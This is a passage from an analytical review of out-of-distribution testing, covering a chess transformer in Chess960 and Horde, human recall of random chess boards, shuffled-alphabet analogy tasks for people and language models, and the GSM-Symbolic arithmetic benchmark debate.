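The two sets of puzzles allow a fairer comparison, since Lichess chose both in the same way. The model's top-1 accuracy was 70.5% on the familiar puzzles and 67.7% on the unfamiliar ones, and it found the whole solution to 58.8% and 54.7% of them respectively. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, chance could produce gaps of this size. The unfamiliar puzzles had slightly shorter solutions, which may have helped the model, and matching the sets by Lichess's difficulty ratings would have made the comparison more reliable. Still, the result suggests that surplus pieces alone did little to reduce accuracy when the best move was clear.

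### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

In a tournament of standard chess, the model played 100 games against each of Stockfish's five weakest levels, and the levels also played each other. The researchers repeated this in Chess960 and in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins Horde by checkmate, and Black wins by capturing every white piece. Stockfish doesn't support Horde, so the opponents there were levels of Fairy-Stockfish, which does. The model also played people and bots on Lichess.

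| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in the tournament | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Lichess rating | 1550 ± 45 | 1571 ± 51 | 1178 ± 68 |
| Share of Lichess players rated lower | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |
| Share of Lichess games against humans | 14% | 57% | 76% |
| Average rating of Lichess opponents | 1572 | 2041 | 1650 |

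The model's tournament score fell by 25 percentage points in Chess960, even though it didn't have to play the opening, where the positions are strangest. Stockfish at full strength played the first ten moves for each side to vary the games, and by then many pieces would have left their unusual starting squares.

Illegal moves could account for part of the fall. If a game takes 40 moves per side and illegal moves are spread evenly, the model would attempt at least one illegal move in about 3% of standard games, 23% of Chess960 games and 81% of Horde games. The paper doesn't specify what happened after an illegal move. If it forfeited the game, the Chess960 score would reflect more frequent illegal moves as well as weaker strategy.

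Horde changes the goal as well as the board, and the FEN line doesn't indicate that Black no longer needs to give checkmate. The model won 31 of its 250 games as White. The paper's text gives 76 wins in 250 games as Black, but its results table shows that 76 is the total for both colours, which leaves 45 for Black. Mészáros and colleagues take the better result as Black as a sign that the model adapted to the new goal. But Black also won 61% of the games between Fairy-Stockfish levels, so the model may just have benefited from playing the better side.

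Testing a model on the same boards under two sets of rules would separate the effect of the new goal from that of the strange position. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* reports such a test of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using a variant in which captures blow up nearby pieces. The models' moves lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much in winning chances under the atomic rules as under the standard ones.

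### Two Chess960 results that seem to disagree

Ruoss and colleagues measured the 515-point drop in Chess960 with a 9-million-parameter model. They concluded that the shift was too large for their models to handle. The later model, with 30 times as many parameters, had nearly the same rating in both games, 1550 and 1571.

A Lichess rating depends heavily on the kind of opponent. In standard chess, the largest model that Ruoss and colleagues trained reached 2299 against bots and 2895 against humans. They suggest that humans resign lost positions while bots play on, that bots punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings in the two groups may not be comparable. *Exact Ratings for Everyone on Lichess*, a recalculation of the site's ratings from a month of games, found that bots are very underrated, so a player who mostly faces bots will get too low a rating.

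The smaller model played mainly bots in both standard chess and Chess960. The later model played 86% of its standard games against bots but only 43% of its Chess960 games. If playing humans raises a rating, the change of opponents raised the later model's Chess960 rating and could hide a drop in strength.

According to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, ratings only compare players within the same pool, and standard chess and Chess960 have separate pools. The later model's rating was 21 points higher in Chess960, but it outranked a smaller share of the players there. Mészáros and colleagues point out that people can't rely on memorised openings in Chess960 either. An unchanged rating could therefore mean that the model and its opponents got worse by about the same amount.

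The Chess960 rating is also hard to reconcile with the opponents' average. Counting draws as half, the model scored 30% against opponents with an average rating of 2041. By the standard formula, a player who scores 30% is about 147 points weaker than the opposition, which would put the model near 1890 instead of 1571. For standard chess, the same calculation gives about 1530, close to the actual 1550. Perhaps the Chess960 opponents were a mixture of humans near the model's own level and very strong bots, which would make their average rating a poor guide to a typical game.

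Draws may have lowered the model's rating in standard chess. The model receives only the current board as input, so it can't detect when a move will repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. On Lichess, it drew 41% of its standard games and 14% of its Chess960 games. If many of the draws in standard games came from winning positions, the model was stronger at standard chess than its rating suggests.

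The tournament avoids most of these problems because the model faced the same five levels of Stockfish in both games. Stockfish searches for its moves and doesn't depend on memorised openings in the way people do. The model's clear drop in the tournament is in the same direction as the earlier result, but its size can't be compared with the earlier 515 points because the tournament ratings are relative to a different group of players.

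### How the conclusion changed

The 2025 preprint presents the results as evidence of compositional generalisation, the ability to combine known rules in new situations. It concludes that such models have more compositional structure than one would expect from "mere statistical pattern matching", and describes the model's adaptation of strategy as "partial but limited".

The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*. It drops "compositionality" from the title and gives that limitation more prominence. Its abstract describes the rule-based reasoning as robust and the strategic reasoning as "more limited", and specifies that the high-quality moves came on "curated" puzzles. The version for ICLR, another conference, is titled *Out-of-Distribution Study of Rule-Based and Strategic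 Reasoning in Chess Transformers* and has the same cautious abstract.

All three versions of the preprint keep the claim that the order in which the model learned suggests an "emergent compositional understanding" of chess. In the preprint's example puzzle, the model first concentrated its probability on moves by its own pieces and only later settled on one knight. But FEN marks each piece's color by letter case, so moving only one's own pieces is among the simplest patterns to learn, and a model that relied on surface patterns might well learn it first too.

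The ICML abstract also keeps the claim that the model "consistently" moves legally in novel configurations. This is fair for the puzzles but generous for the knight boards and for the shuffled starts on which the model selected a piece other than a pawn.

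## Human players and random chess positions

Psychologists used random chess positions decades before machine-learning researchers did. A strong player can look at a position from a game for a few seconds and then rebuild most of it from memory. This ability could come from an unusually good general memory or from knowledge of chess. To find out which, psychologists also showed players the same pieces in a random arrangement, where general memory should still help but knowledge of chess should not.

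### Recall after five seconds

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested three people: a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. The middlegame positions came from games between strong players, at about move 21, with 24 to 26 pieces left. Chase and Simon made random boards by moving the pieces of such positions to random squares.

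On the real middlegame positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. On the random boards, the master placed about two, the amateur two and a half and the beginner three, according to later estimates from the published graph. Chase and Simon concluded that memory for random boards was unrelated to playing strength. The master's advantage on real positions therefore had to come from knowledge of chess.

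Chase and Simon explained skilled players' recall of chess positions by chunks. A chunk is a group of pieces that a player has often seen together and remembers as one unit, such as a castled king behind its three pawns. Short-term memory holds only a few items, but if each item is a chunk of four or five pieces, a few items can cover most of a board. When players reconstructed a position, Chase and Simon counted pieces placed less than two seconds apart as one chunk and treated longer pauses as boundaries between chunks.

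Remembering a whole game seems to have helped very little. In a further test on nine positions from master games, the master recognised four within a second and recalled 83% of the pieces in those, compared with 79% in the others. One player and nine positions provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that a player can still use most of their useful memory on a test that excludes every known position, because that memory consists of familiar parts.

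### The advantage that remained

It became a standard textbook result that experts lose their advantage on random boards, although the evidence came largely from three players who each saw two random middlegame boards in the recall task. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments in which players saw random boards of at least 20 pieces for no more than ten seconds. In all but the 1973 experiment, the strongest group recalled more than the weakest, by between half a piece and five pieces.

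If skill made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in 500 tries. Only two of the experiments had found a statistically significant difference alone, because the effect and most of the groups were small. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about one more piece on random boards and about five more on real positions.

In one of Gobet and Simon's experiments, masters put an average of 1.0 pieces on wrong squares after five seconds, compared with 3.4 for the weakest group. This is evidence against the idea that strong players recall more pieces only because they guess more often. Gobet and Simon prefer the explanation that some chunks survive randomisation by chance, and that players who know more chunks find more of them.

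Shuffling destroys nearly all the large chunks, which make real positions easy to remember, but leaves a few small ones. If a shuffled board has six white pawns, the chance that two of them land on f2 and g2 is 6/64 × 5/63, or about 1 in 134. A player who knows a few hundred equally likely pairs will usually find one or two on any shuffled board. The chance of getting a white king on g1 with white pawns on f2, g2 and h2 is only about 1 in 127,000.

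In simulations, a program that had learned patterns only from real games recalled more of the random boards as it stored more patterns. This supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others. Gobet and Simon also suggest that strong players may have strategies for odd positions, or may know the board's geometry better, such as which squares are a knight's move apart.

### Shuffled pieces and redrawn pieces

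Most of the random boards in this research came from shuffling the pieces of a real position. In a 1998 article on expert memory, Vicente and Wang pointed out that shuffling preserves one regularity of real games, the mix of pieces on the board. A shuffled position from move 20 still has one king per side, about a dozen pawns and seldom more than two queens. A strong player who knows what such positions usually contain could use that knowledge to fill gaps in memory, which might explain the small advantage.

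Vicente and Wang's constraint attunement hypothesis holds that experts remember material better only if it obeys regularities relevant to the goals of the game. It allows experts a small advantage on shuffled boards, because the list of pieces is one such regularity. If the pieces are random too, no such regularity remains and the advantage should disappear. Template theory, an extension of the chunk explanation, predicts a small advantage on both kinds of board, because familiar patterns can arise by chance on either. Tests on the usual shuffled boards therefore couldn't distinguish the two theories.

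For an experiment in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory* (2003), Gobet and Waters used a program to generate random chess positions. For each piece, the program picked a random empty square and then one of the 12 kinds of piece, six white and six black, with equal probability. The table gives the average number of each kind of piece on a whole board.

| | Kings | Queens | Rooks | Bishops | Knights | Pawns |
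|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master games after 20 moves | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| Redrawn boards (expected) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

One of the five redrawn boards in the experiment has three black kings and five black rooks. The chance that a board of 25 pieces gets exactly one king of each colour is 25 × 24 × (1/12)² × (10/12)²³, or about 6%. Gobet and Waters give a figure about half as large, but by either figure nearly all such boards break the rule that a chess position has one king of each colour. People can still memorise a board with three black kings, but asking for a legal move on it makes no sense, so this generator is no use for testing play. The program that generated the language models' random boards falls between the two methods, because it draws most of the pieces afresh but stays within the limits of a side's starting set.

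Gobet and Waters tested 36 tournament players, from weak club players to grandmasters. Each player saw 25 boards for five seconds each, five of every type: real positions, shuffled positions, and positions with a third, two thirds or all of the pieces redrawn. The researchers also ran CHREST, a program that implements template theory, on the same types of board.

| Pieces recalled | Grandmasters | Masters and experts | Stronger club players | Weaker club players | Gain per 100 rating points | Gain predicted by CHREST |
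|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real positions | 83.7% | 61.3% | 55.1% | 40.1% | 35 | 33 |
| Shuffled | 18.3% | 17.0% | 14.1% | 12.3% | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Redrawn | 14.8% | 16.3% | 13.7% | 12.0% | 5.2 | 6.1 |

The gains are in percentage points and are adjusted for age and for scores on a separate test of visual memory. On the British rating scale of the time, 100 points separated an average club player from a grandmaster. Only the predictions for random boards are a real test of CHREST, because the researchers used recall of real positions to choose which versions of the program to compare with each group.

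Skill still helped on the redrawn boards, as template theory predicted and the constraint hypothesis did not, but the effect was tiny. Grandmasters recalled 2.8 percentage points more than the weakest group, or about 0.7 of a piece, and they recalled less than the group just below them. Part of the reported gain comes from the adjustment for age. The grandmasters were on average nine years older than the weakest group, and recall on these boards fell by 2.6 points per decade of age.

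The experiment also can't show whether knowing the usual list of pieces helps. The gain was slightly larger on shuffled boards than on redrawn ones, as the constraint hypothesis predicts, but the difference is well within the margin of error. A researcher who had tested only shuffled boards could have attributed the entire advantage to either chunks or the list of pieces, and the data would not have contradicted either explanation.

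CHREST was least accurate on the boards with a third of the pieces redrawn. It predicted that grandmasters would recall 53.0% of the pieces, but they recalled 28.1%. Some players said that on boards that didn't come from games they had focused on a small area, such as one row. When Gobet and Waters restricted the program to two rows, its results came closer to the players'. They made this change after seeing the data and had not recorded who used the strategy, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. If it's right, strange boards changed how people approached the task as well as how much they recognised.

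### Mirror images and rearranged quarters

Shuffling changes both the pieces' locations and their relations to each other. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, changed only the locations by reflecting real positions. A left-right reflection moves a king from g1 to b1 along with the pawns in front of it. A top-bottom reflection swaps White's and Black's arrangements. Both reflections preserve every attack and defence and, apart from the effect of castling rights, the value of the position.

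The 25 players were five masters, 11 experts (the rank below master) and nine good amateurs. Top-bottom reflection alone made no reliable difference to recall. Left-right reflection, alone or combined with top-bottom reflection, lowered recall from 77.3% to 62.9% for masters, from 49.7% to 38.6% for experts and from 34.5% to 27.5% for amateurs. Gobet and Simon point out that the loss grows with skill, but as a proportion of recall it was about a fifth in every group.

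The reflection experiment tested a suggestion by the psychologist Dennis Holding that one chunk might serve for the same pattern anywhere on the board. If chunks recorded only relations between pieces, reflecting a position would not have reduced recall. In a simulation whose chunks were all tied to particular squares, recall fell by 11.4 percentage points, close to the players' drop of 10.3. The simulation still recalled more than half of the reflected positions, because many patterns it had learned on one side of the board also occur on the other.

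Reflecting a position does not change the material, the checks or the number of legal moves (apart from castling), so none of these can explain the loss. Mirrored boards are an attractive test for machines for the same reason. Gobet and Simon compare their results with Pertti Saariluoma's, who rearranged whole quarters of the board.

| Change to a real position | Relations between pieces | Usual squares | Recall |
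|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters taken from four different positions | Kept within each quarter | Kept | Close to real positions |
| Left-right reflection | Kept | Changed | About a fifth lower |
| All four quarters of one position swapped | Kept within each quarter | Changed | Close to random boards |
| Pieces shuffled | Mostly lost | Changed | Very low |

The boards made by combining quarters from four games are new and may be impossible to reach in play, yet players remembered them about as well as real positions. For this task at least, the newness of the whole board reduced recall very little as long as the parts were familiar and in their usual places.

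In *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001) randomized positions by swapping pieces among the occupied squares, which kept the outline of each position the same. Players watched two alternating pictures of a board and had to find the one piece that changed. Experts were faster than the other players on real positions but not reliably faster on the swapped ones. With only eight experts, the test could easily have missed an advantage as small as the one experts have in recalling random positions.

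### Random material in other fields

Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, asked whether experts' small advantage in recalling random material exists outside chess. They included only studies that shuffled all the elements of the material, such as the lines of a computer program or the notes on a stave. Experts recalled more than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. In the 28 samples with enough data, the average correlation between expertise and recall was .41.

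That figure is probably too high, because small studies with weak results often go unpublished. A standard correction reduced it to .29, so expertise accounts for roughly 8% of the differences in recall instead of 17%. The effect was clear in games, music and programming, but not statistically significant in sports or the remaining fields, with three samples each.

Music had by far the highest correlation, .69. Sala and Gobet attribute this to how the random material was generated. Several of the music experiments used five notes, each on one of nine lines or spaces, so only 9⁵ = 59,049 arrangements were possible. A chess position with 25 pieces on 64 squares allows vastly more, so a random tune is much more likely than a random board to contain something familiar.

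### Finding checks in an unfamiliar notation

The recall experiments measure memory, but the argument about language models concerns whether a player still follows the rules on an unfamiliar board. There is much less human evidence on that, and the closest comes from experiments in which players had to find checks.

Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*, showed players six miniature boards of 4 × 4 squares, each with a king and two possible attackers. Exactly one board had a double check, and the player had to find it as quickly and accurately as possible. Half the trials used the usual chess symbols and half used letters, such as B for a bishop. The 42 participants were 18 rated experts and 24 club players who had never played in a rated tournament.

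| | Errors, symbols | Errors, letters | Time, symbols | Time, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.6% | 0.7% | 3.6 s | 4.8 s |
| Novices | 0.5% | 0.8% | 4.9 s | 5.5 s |

The unfamiliar notation slowed everyone, experts more than novices, but hardly changed accuracy. We would expect this result if people follow the rules just as accurately on unfamiliar boards but take longer to do so.

In an earlier experiment by Reingold and colleagues, however, forty other people, half of whom had hardly ever played chess, saw a single 3 × 3 board and decided in about a second whether the king was in check. Errors rose from 1.9% with symbols to 3.7% with letters, a small but statistically reliable increase. The two experiments differ in players, tasks and pace, so haste is only one possible reason for the extra errors. Still, the extra errors show that people, too, can apply a simple rule less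 accurately when the pieces look unfamiliar.

Neither experiment is a good human baseline for random boards. The notation was unfamiliar, but the arrangements were not especially strange, and a tiny board with two or three pieces has far fewer lines to follow than a full-sized random one. The players only had to notice a check, whereas the language models had to find a move that dealt with it. The players also had dozens of practice trials first, while each model got a single attempt at each board.

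### The missing human baseline

In *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, Petrova (2026) reports on an experiment by Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues. They tested 51 university students with six to 24 months of basic chess training on 20 positions from real games and 20 that a Python script had generated at random. Eleven experienced coaches confirmed that the random positions would never occur in a match. The original study was published in the *Journal of Sports Sciences* as *Cognitive foundations of chess performance in novice players*.

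This was another recall task, with five seconds per board. The students placed more pieces correctly on the real positions than on the random ones, and accuracy on the real positions explained 35% of the differences in their estimated ratings. The result extends the chunk explanation to near-beginners, but the students only rebuilt the random boards and did not choose moves on them. The coaches' review is also a limited check on the generator. A coach can find a board impossible because of its pawns, material or exposed kings, so their agreement confirms that the boards were strange but doesn't show in which respects.

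Gobet and Simon mention that Holding and Reynolds went beyond recall in 1982, using partly random positions to study how players solve problems. Nobody appears to have published how often people propose illegal moves on randomly filled boards.

It would be easy to test human players on the same boards. Twenty-five rated players with 20 boards each could cover all 500 random boards given to the language models, including the 270 with a king in check. If people also made most of their illegal moves when in check, that would support the view that these boards are simply harder to play legally. If people made almost no illegal moves, the models' errors could not be explained by the boards being hard for a careful player, though the format might explain them. A player looking at a diagram can often see a check at a glance, while the models had to work it out from a line of text. Half the players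 should therefore get the FEN line instead of a diagram.

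## Text problems with shuffled alphabets and redrawn numbers

Researchers have tested people and language models on the same letter puzzles in shuffled alphabets, whereas no good human scores exist for random chess boards. People did about as well as with the normal alphabet, but the models did worse. Researchers still disagree about why, and they have a similar disagreement about school arithmetic problems with redrawn numbers.

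### GPT-3 and the normal alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, one string changes into another, and the solver must change a third string in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people turn i j k l into i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to GPT-3 and 57 university students. The changes included extending a sequence, moving a letter forward or back, deleting a repeated letter, correcting a misplaced one and sorting.

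GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students'. If the students had solved half the problems, GPT-3 would have solved 64%. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without being trained on them.

A model's success on alphabet problems may reflect familiarity, because the alphabet is one of the most common sequences in any text collection. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested GPT-3 with a shuffled alphabet and found that it solved few problems, while people's scores stayed high. But their shuffled problems also moved letters by two places instead of one, and GPT-3 had trouble with that larger step even in the normal alphabet.

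### Moving more and more letters

*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) kept the step at one place and varied how many letters were shuffled. A program reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 randomly chosen letters and left the others in place. It made seven alphabets and 420 problems for each of these numbers, plus 420 problems in the normal alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell also made 40 problems from two invented alphabets of ten symbols each. Every problem showed the full alphabet.

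Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the problems, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy stayed roughly constant however many letters had moved. The models' accuracy fell with shuffled letters and fell sharply again with symbols.

The symbol problems used only two of the six kinds of change, so the second fall partly reflects a different mix of problems. That mix can't explain the gap between people and models, because symbol problems made up 14% of the human answers but less than 2% of each model's, and so lowered the human average more.

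Many of the "wrong" answers also follow a reasonable rule. Someone who answers i j k e in the first example has replaced the last letter with e, as the solved pair did. In a sample of errors, Lewis and Mitchell found that 39% of the human errors and 22% of GPT-4's followed such an alternative rule. Counting those answers as correct would raise accuracy to about 85% for people and about 57% for GPT-4, which hardly changes the gap.

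The contrast between people and models is much weaker on harder problems. In a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell added complications such as reversing the third string or doubling its letters. With one complication, people solved 36% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 27%. With three, people solved 26% and GPT-4 solved 20%. Both did poorly in every alphabet with three complications, so those problems are too hard to show who depends on the familiar one.

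### The same problem in two alphabets

The shuffled alphabet that Hodel and West used begins x y l k w b f z t n, and its 13th to 18th letters are q a h v g m. The table shows a worked solution to one of its two-place problems next to the equivalent problem in the normal alphabet.

| | Normal alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | m n o p → m n o r | q a h v → q a h m |
| String to change | d e f g | k w b f |
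| What changed | p became r | v became m |
| Size of the step | Two places, from memory | Find v (16th) and m (18th) in the list, so two places |
| Apply it | Two places after g is i | Find f (7th) and count on two places to t (9th) |
| Answer | d e f i | k w b t |

The rule is the same in both columns, but the shuffled version adds three searches through a list and some counting, so it takes more work as well as being less familiar. If the step were one place, the solver would only have to find neighbours in the list. In this alphabet, v would become g, and f would become z.

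### GPT-4 with code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the models were failing at counting, a known weakness, and not at analogy. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code on 60 problems with one-place steps and 60 with two-place steps. Their error counts imply that it solved 40 of the one-place problems and 30 of the two-place problems. Its scores did not differ significantly from those of nearly 200 people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. The code only looked up the letters' positions, and GPT-4 worked out the rule itself.

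The best evidence for the counting explanation comes from ten problems in which GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a two-place step. It missed nine because it assumed a one-place step without using code to check. It used code to measure the step in the one problem it solved.

But GPT-4 was also told to give only the answer in the condition without code, while in the condition with code it could reason in writing at any length. That difference may account for some or all of the gain, and there was no run with written reasoning and no code to test this. The sample is also small. A score of 40 out of 60 is compatible with a true rate between 54% and 77%, so the match with people is only approximate.

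Counting is also a poor explanation for the one-place problems, because the solver can read a neighbouring letter straight from the list. The code didn't help with every kind of problem either. GPT-4 missed all 20 problems that required correcting a misplaced letter, although 16 of its answers followed a valid alternative rule.

GPT-4's success with code is unlikely to come from having seen the problems in training. Hodel and West's problems were public before GPT-4's training data ended, so Webb and colleagues repeated the test with a new shuffled alphabet and got nearly the same scores.

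### Can the models find the next letter?

A control task can show whether a model can use the altered format at all. Lewis and Mitchell gave the models each alphabet and asked which letter came after or before a given one. The table covers letter pairs that include at least one moved letter, and all symbol pairs.

| Correct answers | 2 letters moved | 5 moved | 10 moved | 20 moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
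| GPT-3, next letter | 82% | 76% | 85% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, next letter | 89% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-4, next letter | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, previous letter | 49% | 72% | 92% | 87% | 94% |
| GPT-4, previous letter | 93% | 97% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

GPT-4 could nearly always find a neighbouring letter. Even if a problem took four such lookups, each with its lowest success rate of 93%, it would get all four right 75% of the time. It averaged 45% on the analogies, so errors in single lookups don't fully explain its failures. It may have struggled with the analogy itself, or with doing several lookups at once without writing anything down. The control task doesn't distinguish these because it requires only one lookup at a time.

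GPT-3.5 was worst at finding the previous letter when only two letters had moved, even though that alphabet is the closest to the normal one. If unfamiliarity alone caused the errors, they should increase with the number of moved letters. A more likely cause is that when the alphabet is nearly normal, the model answers as if it were in its normal order.

Some models failed in a similar way on a task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests for language models. They had to sort words by a new alphabetical order, and they described the new order correctly but kept sorting by the English one. Models can therefore fail because familiar material leads them to a wrong answer, as well as because they lack familiar material they need.

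### Children, Greek letters and symbols

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) compared adults, children aged seven to nine and four language models on problems of the same form in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of keyboard symbols.

| Average score | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
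| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children with the Latin alphabet and clearly worse with symbols. The children's scores stayed steady across alphabets, which shows that the symbol problems are not harder for every solver. Practice may have helped the children, since each alphabet used the same rules, but the models were also given their earlier problems and answers.

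Stevenson and colleagues used two controls to narrow down why the models failed. In one, the models had to repeat letters or symbols, which requires no knowledge of their order. They did this easily in all three alphabets, so they could read and copy the symbols. This makes the text-splitting problem suspected with chess notation an unlikely cause. The models had trouble with rules that depended on the order, especially moving back one place or forward two.

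In the other control, as in Lewis and Mitchell's, the models had to give neighbouring letters. Llama did badly on this with symbols, which could explain its low analogy score with them. Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its analogy score fell from 68% to 46%. So the same low score on symbols can have different causes in different models.

Some of the difficulty remains even when the alphabet is not shuffled. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested small open models on three-letter strings in the normal alphabet. After two examples, the models largely solved problems that moved the last letter forward, but Gemma gave the correct letter only 23.6% of the time when the first letter had to move back.

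These experiments show that models from 2022 to 2024, when they had to answer at once, depended on a familiar alphabet in a way that adults and children did not. The models may still have been able to reason by analogy, since GPT-4 solved many of the same problems when it could write out its work and run code. Current models reason in writing before they answer, but there seem to be no published scores for them on the shuffled-alphabet analogies.

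### New numbers in old word problems

GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. Because it is widely used, its questions may have ended up in models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled each template 50 times to make 50 new versions of a 100-question test.

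Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions than on the original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some original questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesized that current language models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

Changing only the names made little difference to average scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. This comparison is a limited test of memorisation. A model that had memorised an answer would still get it right after a name change, because the answer stays the same. Changing the numbers changes the answer, so a model that repeated the memorised one would be wrong, but scores may also fall because the new numbers make the arithmetic harder.

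### Are the redrawn numbers larger?

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they chose number ranges close to the originals. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) checked the template printed in Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper. In the original question, a child has 62 toys, and the solver subtracts the blocks, stuffed animals and rings to find the number of bouncy balls.

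| | Original number | Range in GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| All toys | 62 | 100 to 500 |
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 |

The template can't reproduce the original question, because both the total and the answer are now too large. The original calculation is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. A typical redrawn one might be 287 − 52 − 47 − 68 = 120, which requires the same reasoning but has more digits.

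To estimate how much harder this is, Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models got plain additions right. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 86.6% of the time with ranges closer to the original, and 82.1% of the time with the GSM-Symbolic ranges. For Llama 3 8B, the estimate fell only from 99.0% to 98.2%.

The plain additions probably overstate how often Phi-3.5-mini makes addition errors when it works through a problem step by step. The estimate based on them implies that sums alone would make about 13% of its answers wrong on questions like this one, yet the model got only 12% of the original test wrong for any reason. The estimate also comes from a single template. For both reasons, it is weak evidence that larger numbers explain most of the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole test, from 88.0% to 82.1%.

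The shift affects the whole dataset, not just one template. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of questions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.12, which means that for some value, the share of numbers at or below it is 12 percentage points lower in the redrawn questions. The shift is moderate, but far too large to be due to chance.

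### How much of a drop is noise?

A score on 100 questions has a wide margin of error. Ivanova and colleagues used the Wilson interval, which for a share p of n answers is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For Phi-3.5-mini's 88 correct answers out of 100:

(0.88 + 0.019 ± 1.96 × 0.0339) / 1.038 = 0.866 ± 0.064

The interval runs from 80.2% to 93.0%. The score of 82.1% on the redrawn questions lies inside it, so by this measure the drop could be due to chance.

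Noise also explains the variation in scores across the 50 new versions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues treated as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model has an 82.1% chance of solving each question independently, its scores on 100-question tests have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores typically differ by about 17 points. For Phi-3.5-mini, the actual gap was around 15.

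When Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately, three did significantly worse on the redrawn questions and one did significantly better. The other 21 may also have been affected, since a test with 100 original questions will miss most drops of five points. When they analysed seven models from different families together, they found weak evidence of a general decline, but the result depended on whether they chose the largest or smallest model from each family.

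Running more redrawn versions wouldn't reduce the uncertainty much, because it comes mainly from having only 100 original questions. Making templates for all 1,319 GSM8K test questions would reduce the margin of error on an 88% score from about six points to less than two.

The Wilson interval also doesn't account for the fact that every redrawn question has an original with the same story. Some stories are harder for a model than others, and comparing each original with its own variants removes this source of noise. Ivanova and colleagues couldn't do this because they didn't have the results for individual questions. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that matches the questions in this way. Eight of the 20, including Phi-3.5-mini, showed a significant change. We would expect one such result by chance among 20 models, so eight is more than noise,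 but it is well short of the general decline that the original paper described.

### What larger numbers leave unexplained

Długosz and colleagues then added up the logarithms of the numbers in each question, a rough measure of how many digits a solver has to handle. After they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Larger numbers clearly account for part of the drop, but some of it may remain even in those four models, since a small shift can push a borderline result over the significance threshold.

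The researchers also changed the worked examples in the prompt. In some runs, the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2's performance drop persisted when the examples were only reworded but disappeared when the model wrote programs, which suggests that arithmetic errors caused it.

Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B fit the memory explanation better. The size of the numbers had little effect on them, and their scores dropped only with the standard GSM8K examples. Długosz and colleagues attribute this to patterns learned from training data. The standard examples may help a model recall solutions to the original questions, and that advantage would disappear with a new prompt. The researchers acknowledge that the models might instead be sensitive to the prompt's format.

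Redrawing each number with as many digits as the original would have avoided much of this dispute. A memorised answer would still be wrong, and the arithmetic would be about as hard as before.

### Irrelevant details and newer models

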